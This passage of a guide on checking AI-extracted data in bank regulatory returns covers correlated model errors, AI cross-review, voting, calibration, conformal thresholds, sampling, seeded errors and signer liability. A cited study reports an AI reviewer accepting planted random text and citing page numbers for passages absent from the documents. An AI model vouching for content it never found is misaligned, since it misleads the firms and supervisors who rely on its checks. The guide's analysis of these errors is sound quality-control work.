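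If the models' errors were independent, the second model would be wrong on only 1% of the fields the first model got wrong, the same rate as on any other field. On average, both models would be wrong on one field, and fewer than one error would go unnoticed because the models agreed. About 198 fields would go to a person.

When models make correlated errors, more mistakes get through and the models disagree less often. A firm that sees few disagreements may have very accurate models, or its models may be making the same mistakes.

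For two models that each make E errors, where s is the share of the first model's errors on which the second is also wrong, and v is the share of those cases in which the values match:

errors that pass = E × s × v

fields sent to a person = E × (2 − s − s × v)

| Second model also wrong (s) | Same wrong value (v) | Errors that pass | Fields sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 60% | 0.6 | 198 |
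| 10% | 60% | 6 | 184 |
| 30% | 60% | 18 | 152 |
| 60% | 60% | 36 | 104 |
| 60% | 87% | 52 | 88 |

The second model's accuracy mainly affects the reviewers' workload. If it made 500 errors instead of 100, but still had 30 in the same fields as the first model's errors, the same 18 errors would pass and 552 fields would go to a person.

*MADP* (2026) describes a document-processing system that assigns more confidence to a value when several models agree on it. That is reasonable in every row of the table, because even in the last row only about 0.5% of the agreed fields are wrong. It stops being reasonable when many of the errors share a cause that affects both models.

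### How often models choose the same wrong answer

The 60% in the calculation comes from the largest study of correlated errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The study used two public collections of test results to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
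|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the Helm data, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Buying the second model from another supplier therefore does not guarantee different errors.

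These data are largely multiple-choice questions, so a model that errs has only a few wrong answers to choose from. Mapping is similar because the model chooses from a fixed list of lines. Extraction has no such list, but a loan agreement usually contains only a few amounts that a model could mistake for the principal, so two models that both get it wrong may well both choose the facility limit.

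Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the models' deviations from human ratings were correlated too. But these ratings are subjective, and none of the three datasets provides a figure for the 30% in the calculation.

Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. There is also some evidence from outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But a surprising event makes most forecasts wrong in the same direction, and nothing comparable happens when a model reads a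 contract.

### Blind extraction with GPT-5.2 and Gemini

The extraction study by Vivekanantha and colleagues is closer to the work on a regulatory return. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted 48 fields from eight articles about repeat knee-ligament surgery in young people, using identical prompts and without access to each other's answers. Two medical students extracted the same data by hand, and a surgical trainee checked their work and then graded the models' answers against it.

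| | Gemini correct | Gemini partly correct | Gemini incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 correct** | 315 | 8 | 5 |
| **GPT-5.2 partly correct** | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| **GPT-5.2 incorrect** | 9 | 1 | 15 |

GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields, and Gemini was also wrong on 15 of them. That is 60%, twice the share assumed in the calculation. If their errors had been independent, Gemini would have been wrong on one or two of the 25. The researchers don't report how often the two models gave the same wrong value. If they did so on 60% of the fields both got wrong, then on a return where each model made 100 errors, 36 would pass the cross-check.

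The paper's main claim is that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields, or 95.1%, but its table adds up to 339, or 88.3%. Neither figure helps a firm much, because the firm doesn't know in advance which model is right. It needs to know how many of the matching answers are wrong, which is harder to judge because both models were only partly correct on 28 fields. Most of these answers left out a detail, such as the range around an average. If both models left out the same detail, code would treat the incomplete answers as a match.

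This study is small, and the grader knew the answers came from AI. It supports using blind extraction to find errors that only one model makes, but it also suggests that the 30% estimate of the overlap could be too low.

### One model reviewing another's output

A reviewing model can miss most errors even when it didn't make them. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, the study with the 40 swapped cells described earlier, researchers planted 39 errors in data that a person had extracted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found two. It accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also accepted three of four passages of random text and cited page numbers for two of them, although the passages weren't in the documents. Ordinary code can check whether a cited page contains the value, as in the tracing method described earlier.

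Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and it had to check five documents in one request, which the researchers think may have hurt its performance. A more explicit prompt helps, though perhaps not enough. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and asked two older models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to check specific things, such as whether numbers in the abstract matched the tables.

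*Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026) reports a better result. A model judged whether information extracted from technical documents about network switches was correct, and its judgments agreed well with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.72 to 0.80 across three tasks). In the task with the lowest agreement, only two disagreements were real errors that the model missed. In others, the model reported errors that didn't exist. In a return, false alarms like these would take time, but the value would stay correct if a person checked them.

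Using one model to review another can also distort a firm's estimate of its error rate. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that the marking models overstated the accuracy of weaker ones, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The firm's estimate is likely to be too low when the two models share errors.

### Does the reviewer need to be a different model?

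Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this directly. He used 30 software artefacts (pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts) generated by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Claude and three models from other developers reviewed them in 900 sessions. The main comparison paired one review by Claude in a new session with either another by Claude or one by GPT-5.4.

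| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair's advantage could come from GPT-5.4 being a different model or a better reviewer. Comparing the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, helps separate these explanations. On the 29 artefacts with no failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. This gain of 4.1 percentage points was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the advantage came from using different models.

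The two models also tended to find the same errors. Claude found 56 in its first run, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were common to both. If their findings had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 24. Neither model found the other 65 errors, more than 40% of the total.

The headline figures are also the best of several runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Fewer than a third of the problems reported by Claude and GPT-5.4 matched a planted error, although some of the rest may have been real faults that were already there.

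Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, found 20% of the errors per session on average, compared with 27% for Claude in a new session. Asking Claude for a second review in the conversation where it had written the material gave significantly worse results than one review in a new session.

Song's paper is a single-author preprint about software, and all the material was in Korean. A program matched the reported problems to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand, so firms shouldn't apply the paper's percentages to regulatory returns. The experiment still shows why a firm testing a second model should compare it with two runs of the better model, as well as with two runs of the one it already has.

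### What a vote can settle

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested majority voting by seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model checked ten articles five times against 23 reporting criteria. The study then compared the majority answers with the judgements of two human reviewers, using only cases where the reviewers agreed.

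| Vote among five runs of one model | Majority answer matched the reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

On these yes-or-no questions, a 3–2 vote was hardly more accurate than a coin toss. The size of the majority therefore helps show which fields need human review, but a firm shouldn't file the majority value when the vote is split. Even unanimous answers were wrong in about 7% of cases, and that was after the researchers had excluded the fifth of cases on which the human reviewers disagreed.

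A vote among five different models, each run once, matched the reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for a vote among five runs of one model.

Repeated runs can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. In a separate test, the seven models extracted scientific measurements and their conditions from 18 articles. They got 76.4% of values right in all five runs, 19.2% right in only some runs, and 4.4% wrong in every run. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) found the same problem with a GPT-5.6 model, whose repeated runs generally agreed with each other more than with the correct answers.

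A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In the test of Colombian law, the majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Each model's vote counted equally, including that of the weakest model, which was right only 57.7% of the time. A firm with one clearly better model should use the others to find doubtful fields instead of letting them outvote it.

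### When the models agree and the human record differs

Sometimes several models agree on a value that contradicts existing human data. Romanov and colleagues found errors in their reference data this way, including a wrong conversion factor and a wrong temperature. In these cases, almost all the models had given a value different from the published one.

But agreement alone doesn't show who is right. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), two OpenAI models agreed with each other on one field in 87.1% of cases but matched the human data in 77.6% and 80.0%. The researchers suspect that the human data were inconsistent. However, both models came from the same company, and a shared misreading of the field would produce the same pattern. If two models contradict a balance that staff entered in the ledger, someone has to check the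 loan documents before changing either record.

### What different models can still have in common

Two models can come from different companies and still receive the same faulty material. The examples below use the Harlow loan.

| What the models share | How both get the same wrong value | What would make the check more independent |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned text | The scanning software turned $40,000,000 into $46,000,000 | Give one model the page images |
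| Set of documents | The file lacks an amendment that changed the maturity date | Compare the file with the lending team's own list of documents |
| Prompt | It describes the principal as "the amount of the facility", so both models choose $60 million | Have another person write the second prompt from the reporting instructions |
| Reading of a rule | Both prompts include a summary that puts every rental company in item 9.a | Ask one model only for facts about the borrower and have code apply a rule that a person wrote |
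| The first answer | A reviewing model looks for 60,000,000 and finds it | Hide the first answer |

Scanning errors of this kind occur. Two of the articles that Romanov and colleagues used were available only as images, and text recognition corrupted the exponents in their numbers. Any model relying on that text would have started from the wrong figures.

A shared misreading of a rule is the most serious case because it can produce a whole group of related errors, while the earlier arithmetic treats the 100 errors as scattered. If both models use the summary that puts every rental company in item 9.a, they will agree on the wrong item for all 150 rental-company loans, and the cross-check will flag none of them.

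Now suppose the second model instead reads each borrower's documents and reports whether the company provides financing, citing the relevant passages. Code written by someone who knows the instructions then applies the definition of item 9.a. If the model gets the facts right, all 150 loans will show up as disagreements.

Disagreements between models can also reveal that a field's definition is unclear. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, one field recorded why the police had stopped a driver. Human annotators disagreed over whether erratic driving meant suspected intoxication or a traffic violation, and so did the models. The researchers concluded that the category needed a more explicit rule.

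### Choosing and testing the second model

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to create a second check, but it may not change the answers much. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) compared a small and a full-sized model extracting information from hospital discharge summaries, using three versions of the prompt. Switching models changed the answers substantially more than switching prompts. A new prompt is still worthwhile if it corrects a faulty definition, because every model given that definition is likely to repeat the mistake.

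A small model may disagree with a large one mainly because it makes more errors of its own, and a person then has to settle the extra disagreements. The best second model is about as accurate as the first but makes its errors on different fields. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such models may be hard to find, since accurate models tend to make the same errors.

A firm can test candidate models on past fields whose correct values it has established from the documents. It should count the errors that each pair of models shares and how often the wrong values match, and put the results into the formulas above. However, a model with an error rate of 1% makes only about 20 errors in 2,000 fields. If a second model shared six of those, the true overlap could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The firm should therefore include many fields of the kinds that have caused trouble before,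 especially mapping decisions, and repeat the test when a supplier changes its model.

Once the check is in use, the disagreements provide no information about errors that both models make. To find those, a person has to examine some of the fields on which the models agree, without seeing the models' value.

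## Choosing what people check and measuring what they miss

At two minutes a field, 100 hours of reviewer time covers 3,000 of the 10,000 fields in the illustrative return. Routing means deciding which fields to check. The firm also has to use some of those hours to measure the errors that remain, including errors in the fields that seem safest.

### Confidence, consequence and disagreement

A firm can rank fields by how much misstatement it expects to prevent per minute of checking:

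priority = chance that the field is wrong × amount misstated if it is / minutes to check

Suppose the AI system is 99.5% confident in the balance of a $200 million loan and 80% confident in the balance of a $50,000 loan. If an error could misstate the whole balance, the expected misstatement is $1 million for the large loan and $10,000 for the small one. A firm that chose which balances to check by confidence alone would check only the small loan.

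The dollar amount should include everything that depends on the same decision. The definition that put 150 rental companies in item 9.a moved $600 million, an average of $4 million each, so reviewers should check it as carefully as they would a single $600 million item. Dates and codes have no dollar amount, so someone who knows how the supervisor uses them has to judge how serious an error would be.

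Auditors also treat large items separately. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US-listed companies, requires auditors to examine an item individually if they can't justify leaving it to a sample, for example because an error in that item alone could exceed the total misstatement they can tolerate.

Disagreement between checks is another reason to send a field to a person. Two models may give different values, the ledger may show a different balance, or a statistical test may find the value unusual. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a way to check AI-produced research results, also uses disagreement between tools as a reason for human review.

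| Reason to check a field | Example | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A maturity date on a poor scan | A clear passage that the system misunderstood |
| Large consequence | The balance of a $200 million loan | Many small errors with one cause |
| Disagreement | Two models give different principals | An error that both models make |
| Random selection | Any field | Errors that affect very few fields |

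### Testing calibration on labelled fields

To test whether confidence scores are calibrated, a firm needs labelled fields, meaning fields whose correct values someone has established from the documents and reporting instructions. The firm sorts these fields into bands by score and compares each band's average score with the share of its fields that are correct. The next table shows an invented result for a past return with 10,000 fields.

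| Score | Fields | Average score | Share correct | Wrong fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 200 | 82% | 85% | 30 |
| 90% to 97% | 500 | 95% | 95% | 25 |
| 97% to 99% | 1,300 | 98.2% | 98.5% | 20 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 3,000 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 15 |
| Above 99.9% | 5,000 | 99.97% | 99.8% | 10 |

A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of fields in each band. Here it is only about 0.2 percentage points. In the top band, ten fields are wrong, whereas the scores imply 1.5. These extra errors barely affect the ECE because the gap in that band is only 0.17 points. For a return, the firm should look at the number of errors in the highest band as well as the ECE.

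If the scores are badly calibrated, the firm can use labelled fields to correct them. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on data that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices. A separate model scored each field using signals such as the legibility of the text and whether two differently worded requests gave the same value. A correction fitted on other fields reduced the scores' ECE from 19.9 percentage points to 3.4. It did not make the scores better at ranking correct fields above wrong ones, as their AUC was 0.928 before the correction and 0.926 after.

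Kumar, who works for a software company, tested only 267 fields, far too few to measure error rates below 1%. The paper also reports an impossibly high accuracy for the most confident 80% of fields. Only 73.3% of all fields were correct, so accuracy in that group couldn't have exceeded 91.6%. A more useful finding for returns is that confidence scores were well calibrated for numbers, but high scores for free text were overconfident. A firm should therefore test amounts, dates and mapping decisions separately.

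The labels can be wrong too. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance, including classifying clients under EU rules. One client's figures fell below every threshold, but the answer key listed the client as meeting them. Two models lost marks for the right answer, and a third looked perfect because its answer contained the same error as the key. The study's automated checks all passed, and Ahuja found the error only because the result looked implausible. If a firm labels its fields using a misread definition, its scores can likewise seem well calibrated even when every rental-company loan is on the wrong line.

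### Where to set the threshold

The firm sends a reviewer the fields that score below a threshold and accepts the rest. The next table uses the invented results above and the assumption that the reviewer takes two minutes per field and finds 80% of the errors in the fields she checks.

| Check fields scoring below | Fields checked | Hours | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 7 | 24 | 76 |
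| 97% | 700 | 23 | 44 | 56 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 67 | 60 | 40 |
| 99.9% | 5,000 | 167 | 72 | 28 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 333 | 80 | 20 |

In the lowest band, the reviewer finds an error about every 17 minutes. Checking the 5,000 highest-scoring fields takes another 167 hours and finds eight errors, or one every 21 hours. With 100 hours, the firm could check every field that scores below 99% and have 33 hours left for large items and random checks.

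The reviewer may also catch a larger share of the errors in the fields routed to her than she would across the whole return, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. About 8% of fields below 97% are wrong, compared with 1% of all fields.

The table makes the choice look easier than it is, because the firm already knows where the errors were. On a new return, it has to use a threshold from past data. Ahuja imitated this by choosing each threshold on half the cases and testing it on the other half, with a limit of 1% wrong answers after review. People had to review all the output of tools that gave no confidence scores, because there was nothing to rank it by. When the models had to cite sources and state their confidence, people needed to review 49% of the output on average, and the error rate stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. With thresholds chosen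 in hindsight, the average would have been 40%.

When the models rechecked their own answers, the share sent for review fell to 44% and 16 of 20 set-ups stayed within the limit, but processing time nearly doubled. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. The calculation also treats every error that reaches a reviewer as caught, so a real firm would file more errors.

### What conformal methods guarantee

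Conformal methods use labelled fields to choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a firm wants at most 0.1% of the fields it accepts without review to be wrong. In a simple version, it picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong fields accepted + 1) / (all fields accepted + 1) ≤ 0.001

The counts come from the labelled fields. To meet the condition, the firm needs at least 999 accepted fields if none is wrong, and at least 1,999 if one is wrong. If no threshold meets the condition, a person checks everything.

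The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI model works or on its scores being calibrated. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) describes a method that controls errors among accepted cases for any trained model. The guarantee does require the data to be exchangeable, which means that the labelled and new fields could be shuffled together without changing their statistical behaviour. A new kind of contract, a change of AI model or a revised definition, such as the new one for item 9.a, can break this assumption.

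The fields a firm accepts aren't a random subset of all fields, so a guarantee for all fields doesn't automatically apply to them. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains that selection disrupts exchangeability and develops a method that accounts for this.

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) shows how the simple version can fail on real documents. Gurram used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract fields from shop receipts and set a 10% limit on errors among accepted fields. He then randomly split the receipts into labelled and test halves 40 times.

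In trials on 6,901 fields, 41.6% of fields were accepted when the confidence score and the threshold were fitted to the same data, but 12.7% of the accepted fields were wrong. The error rate exceeded the limit in 95% of trials. Fitting the score and the threshold to separate documents reduced the share accepted to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%.

Errors also clustered within receipts, so the labelled fields provided only about half as much evidence as the same number of fields with independent errors would have. Errors are likely to cluster within credit agreements too, because one misread amendment can make several fields wrong.

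Even when the method works, the simple version limits the error rate only on average. On the full set of 13,859 fields, it accepted 31.8% with an average error rate of 9.6%, but the rate was above 10% in almost half the trials. Stricter versions limit the chance of exceeding the target. The only one whose assumptions suited whole documents accepted 6.0% of fields on average, and none in almost half the trials. It used a different confidence score from the simple version, so the stronger guarantee doesn't explain the whole gap.

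The simple version did much better in a separate check by people. Three annotators who could not see the automatic labels examined 149 accepted fields and found two wrong (1.3%). One reason is that the automatic labels were too strict, as 21% of the receipt fields they marked wrong were correct. Gurram works for an AI company, but he reports the weak results prominently.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested a similar approach at OCBC, a Singaporean bank, using public collections of invoices and advertising orders. The models' own confidence signals had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.74. The AUC rose to between 0.90 and 0.99 with a combined score that took account of whether the text was legible, whether the value was in the usual place on the page, and whether a second model agreed. Depending on the collection, the bank's method could accept 49% to 72%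 of fields without review with a limit of 10% errors, and 28% to 68% with a limit of 5%.

These targets are much too loose for a return. In the illustrative return, only 1% of fields are wrong before review, so a firm could meet a 10% limit without checking any. In the tests, only about half to two-thirds of the extracted values were correct. The tests support using combined scores to rank fields, but they don't show how many fields a firm could accept at a limit of 0.1%. Position on the page should also help less with credit agreements than with invoices, which repeat the same layouts.

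### Why confident fields need random checks

A high score doesn't rule out a wrong value. In an invoice example from Jin and colleagues, Gemini was 94% confident in a date of issue that was actually the time of printing. Their combined score gave the date an 8% chance of being right. Better scores can therefore catch some of these errors, but we can't assume they catch them all.

If people review only low-scoring fields, the firm never learns how many high-scoring fields are wrong. It may then update its scores using only corrections to low-scoring fields, which leaves the errors in high-scoring fields in place. The firm therefore needs to check a random sample of the fields it would otherwise accept without review. Jin and colleagues note that mandatory sample checks at banks already include automatically approved items, which provides a steady supply of new labels.

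Suppose the firm checks 500 of the 5,000 fields with scores above 99.9% and finds one error. Its best estimate is ten errors among the 5,000, though an estimate based on one error is very uncertain. As in independent extraction, the reviewer shouldn't see the score.

Random checks also show when an old threshold has stopped working. If a model update doubled the number of confident mistakes without changing how many fields pass the threshold, the reviewers' workload would stay the same and give the firm no warning. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines clinical cases released without review to distinguish a reduction in review from a reduction in risk. Once the errors have changed, the firm has to choose the threshold again. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends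 monitoring for such changes and recalibrating when they exceed a set limit.

### A large test on public funding applications

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few reports of routing in daily use. It describes a system that used GPT-4o to read invoices and other documents for a Portuguese programme that reimburses people for energy-efficient home improvements. The system compared the extracted values with those the applicant had entered, marked matching items as needing no verification, and flagged mismatches for a manual check. It also sent documents in unsupported formats, about 10% of the total, to a person.

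The programme received about 80,000 applications. Marques and colleagues examined some 7,000 verifications from 200 of them and concluded that, on average, 76% needed no human intervention. They counted a verification towards this figure if it was correct or obviously wrong, such as one with a misplaced digit or incorrect capitalisation.

The 76% is therefore not an accuracy rate, and it doesn't show that the system could have identified those items in advance. A misplaced digit may be harmless if an experienced evaluator sees it, but in a return that nobody checks it could turn $40 million into $400 million.

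Marques and colleagues also report that 88% of the outputs were accurate and that cases where the system overlooked a real discrepancy were rare. The 88% is hard to reconcile with the 76%, because every accurate output should have counted as needing no intervention. The 76% is an average over the main sections of the application, so different weighting may explain part of the gap, but Marques and colleagues don't address this.

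Productivity rose by about 20%, less than one might expect from either figure. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which is encouraging, though other things may have changed between the two periods. Some reviewers who joined after the system was in use lost confidence in it because of minor errors and false alerts. The study supports routing simple comparisons between documents, but it does not justify a bank leaving 76% of its fields unchecked.

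### How many fields to sample

Audit sampling means examining some items to draw a conclusion about all of them. If a share p of the fields is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen fields contain no error is:

(1 − p)^n

With p at 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% when n reaches 2,995. So if a firm checks about 3,000 random fields after all its other checks and finds no errors, it can claim with 95% confidence that the residual error rate is below 0.1%. Dividing three by the error rate gives the approximate sample size, so a claim of less than 1% needs about 300 fields.

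Finding one error raises the sample size needed for the 0.1% claim to about 4,700, and finding two raises it to about 6,300. The firm should choose the sample size before it starts, because otherwise it could stop whenever the result looked good.

Checking 3,000 fields at two minutes each takes 100 hours. If they all come from one return with 10,000 fields, about 2,600 are enough, because the firm has then checked about 26% of the return. The firm could also spread the work over four quarters, but the claim would then apply to the four returns together, and a change of model or instructions halfway through could make the average meaningless.

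Sampling whole contracts reduces the amount of reading, but fields from the same contract tend to share errors. If this halves the effective sample size, as in Gurram's receipts, the firm needs to check about 6,000 fields instead of 3,000.

The calculation also assumes that the checker finds every error in the sample. The PCAOB standard warns that an auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document she has examined. If the checker finds only 80% of errors, a sample of 3,000 in which she finds none supports a claim that the error rate is below 0.125%, not 0.1%. Sampled fields therefore warrant a slower check than ordinary review, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the AI system's value.

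A sample of reported loans cannot reveal a loan that is missing from the return. To find omissions, the firm has to sample loans from another record, such as the ledger, and check that each one appears in the return.

American bank examiners use much smaller samples to test mortgage data. Under guidelines from FFIEC (2017), they draw 79 random entries from a lender's register of 501 to 100,000 entries. They check 35 first and stop if no field has two or more errors. Otherwise they check the rest, and if they find four errors in the same field, the lender has to correct that field throughout the register. Examiners ignore small differences, including loan amounts that are off by $1,000 or less.

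This is a sensible way to find fields with many errors, but it can't establish a very low error rate. If 1% of the entries in a field were wrong, the chance of finding four errors among 79 would be less than 1%.

### What a random sample can miss

Suppose a bank misreads the rule for a rare type of loan. It has only five such loans, worth $100 million each, and the mistake makes five of the return's 10,000 fields wrong. A random sample of 500 fields has a 77% chance of missing all five, and a sample of 3,000 still has a 17% chance. The mistake puts $500 million on the wrong line, but the bank could correctly claim that fewer than 0.1% of its fields are wrong, because five errors are only 0.05%.

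It is better to check every item above a certain amount and sample the rest by group than to draw a larger random sample, which adds a lot of review work. For mapping, loans could be grouped by the rule that assigns them to a line, with a few checked from each group, as in independent extraction. The PCAOB standard allows auditors to group items similarly, by size or by the controls that apply to them.

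When the sample contains an error, the firm has to find out why. The PCAOB standard distinguishes carelessness from a misunderstanding of instructions. A single mistyped date can be used to estimate how common such slips are, but if someone misread a rule, the firm has reason to check every other loan under that rule. FFIEC's guidelines also allow examiners to require a correction for fewer than four errors if the mistake would distort analysis, as when a lender records withdrawn applications as denials.

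### Seeded errors

A firm can check a random sample to measure the errors that remain. To measure how well reviewers find errors, it can seed some by changing correct values to wrong ones, without telling the reviewers which values it changed, and count how many they find.

Suppose the firm plants 50 errors and reviewers find 30 of them, a detection rate of 60%. They also find 60 real errors in the same work. If they find real errors at the same rate, the work contained 100 real errors (60 / 0.6), and 40 remain.

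With only 50 seeded errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 46% and 72%. This puts the total number of real errors between about 83 and 130, with about 23 to 70 remaining. With 200 seeded errors and the same detection rate, the range for the total would narrow to about 90 to 113.

The range doesn't allow for seeded errors that are easier to find than real ones. Suppose there are 60 real copying errors, of which reviewers find 54, and 40 real mapping errors, of which they find six. If all 50 seeded errors are copying errors, reviewers will find about 45 of them, or 90%. The firm will then divide the 60 real errors found by 0.9 and estimate that there are about 67, when there are 100.

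The best seeded errors therefore come from mistakes the firm's own AI system has made, including reporting the facility limit instead of the principal and misapplying the definition. The firm should calculate a separate detection rate for each type of error. It also has to change the supporting evidence where necessary, because a seeded $60 million will be much easier to find than a real error if the system's cited passage still contains the correct $40 million.

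Too many seeded errors can make reviewers unusually alert. Adding 50 seeded errors to the illustrative return raises the share of wrong fields from 1% to 1.5%. A firm can avoid alerting reviewers by spreading the errors over several returns, as the mammogram study described earlier did by adding its cases slowly.

No seeded error should reach the supervisor. It is safest to plant errors in a copy of the data and transfer only the corrections of real errors to the return. Before filing, software should compare every seeded field with its original value, recalculate the totals, and block submission if anything differs. Someone should also check for indirect changes. For example, a reviewer who finds a seeded mapping error might change the mapping rule itself, which would affect real loans.

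In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends planting errors in AI output and sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. He also suggests studying why reviewers missed real errors. The article doesn't report a test of either idea. Anonymity makes sense because staff who fear punishment may flag every doubtful field or resent the exercise. The firm should tell reviewers that it plants errors, though not when or where, and ask them to treat every error as real. Otherwise someone who finds a serious mistake might assume it was planted and not report it.

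### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Two reviewers who check the same fields independently can estimate the number of errors in the same way:

total errors = errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both

Suppose reviewer A finds 60 errors, reviewer B finds 50, and 40 of those errors were found by both. B has found 40 of A's 60 errors, or two-thirds. If B's 50 errors are also two-thirds of all the errors, the total is 75. Together the reviewers found 70 different errors, so five should remain.

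But the same results could come from a return with 100 errors. Suppose 75 are easy to find and 25 involve a definition that both reviewers misread. A finds 60 of the 75 easy errors (80%) and B finds 50 (67%). If they work independently, they will have about 40 in common. The formula gives 75 again because it counts only the errors that each reviewer had some chance of finding. It therefore implies that five errors remain, when there are actually 30.

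This underestimate can be large. Song's test of AI reviewers, described earlier, had 150 planted errors, but the formula gives a total of about 102 when applied to the ones that Claude and GPT-5.4 found.

The estimate is also too low if B can see A's marks, because she will find more of the same errors. It can be too high if A concentrates on amounts and B on mapping, because they will find few of the same errors. A firm should have both reviewers check everything in the sample without seeing each other's work, and estimate the total for each type of error separately. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

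The method's advantage is that it needs no planted errors or answer key. It uses data that independent extraction already produces, as long as someone has determined which of the disputed values are wrong.

### Why detection rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a return has 100 errors and the firm applies two checks, each of which finds 60% of them when used alone. If the checks are independent, the first leaves 40 errors and the second finds 60% of those, leaving 16.

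Now suppose 80 of the 100 errors are easy to find and 20 are hard. Each check finds 75% of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, so it still finds 60 in total.

| | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After the first check | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| After the second check | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| After a third check of the same kind | about 1 | 20 | about 21 |

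The second check finds only 15 of the 40 errors that reach it, a detection rate of 37.5% instead of 60%. Multiplying the original rates gives 16 remaining errors after two checks and about six after three, but the actual numbers are 25 and 21.

To calculate the combined effect correctly, the firm has to measure the second check on the errors that got past the first:

errors left = original errors × (1 − first detection rate) × (1 − second detection rate on what remains)

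Similarly, under the PCAOB standard, auditors evaluate controls together as a single procedure when it takes a combination of them to reduce a risk.

The firm can do this directly by seeding errors in a copy of the extracted data before the validation rules run, then following them through the anomaly tests, the second model and human review. Counting how many survive gives the detection rate of the whole process without assuming that the checks are independent. It also shows which types of error survive most often, and so where another check would help. In the example, a third check of the same kind removes about four of the 25 remaining errors, while one that found only half of the hard errors would remove ten.

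## Accountability for returns and correction of filed errors

If a bank files a return with 150 rental-company loans on the wrong line, the supervisor will hold the bank responsible, whether an employee or an AI system put them there. The officer who signed the return may also have to explain the error.

### What the signature asserts

The holding company's chief financial officer, or whoever does that job, signs the FR Y-9C and attests that the company prepared it according to the Federal Reserve's instructions and that it is true and correct to the best of the officer's knowledge and belief. The Call Report also needs directors' signatures, three at a national bank.

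No chief financial officer can personally check 10,000 fields, and a return of that size will probably contain some errors. The officer is attesting to a belief about the return, and needs to base it on which checks the firm ran, what they found, and how many errors probably remain.

The quality of those checks can affect the penalty for a wrong return. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, the maximum for a false report is $2,000 a day if the error was unintentional and the company had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. Otherwise it is $20,000 a day. For a knowing or reckless falsehood, it is $1 million a day or 1% of the company's assets, whichever is less. Regulators raise these amounts for inflation. The company has to prove that an error was inadvertent, and the daily penalty can continue until it corrects the return.

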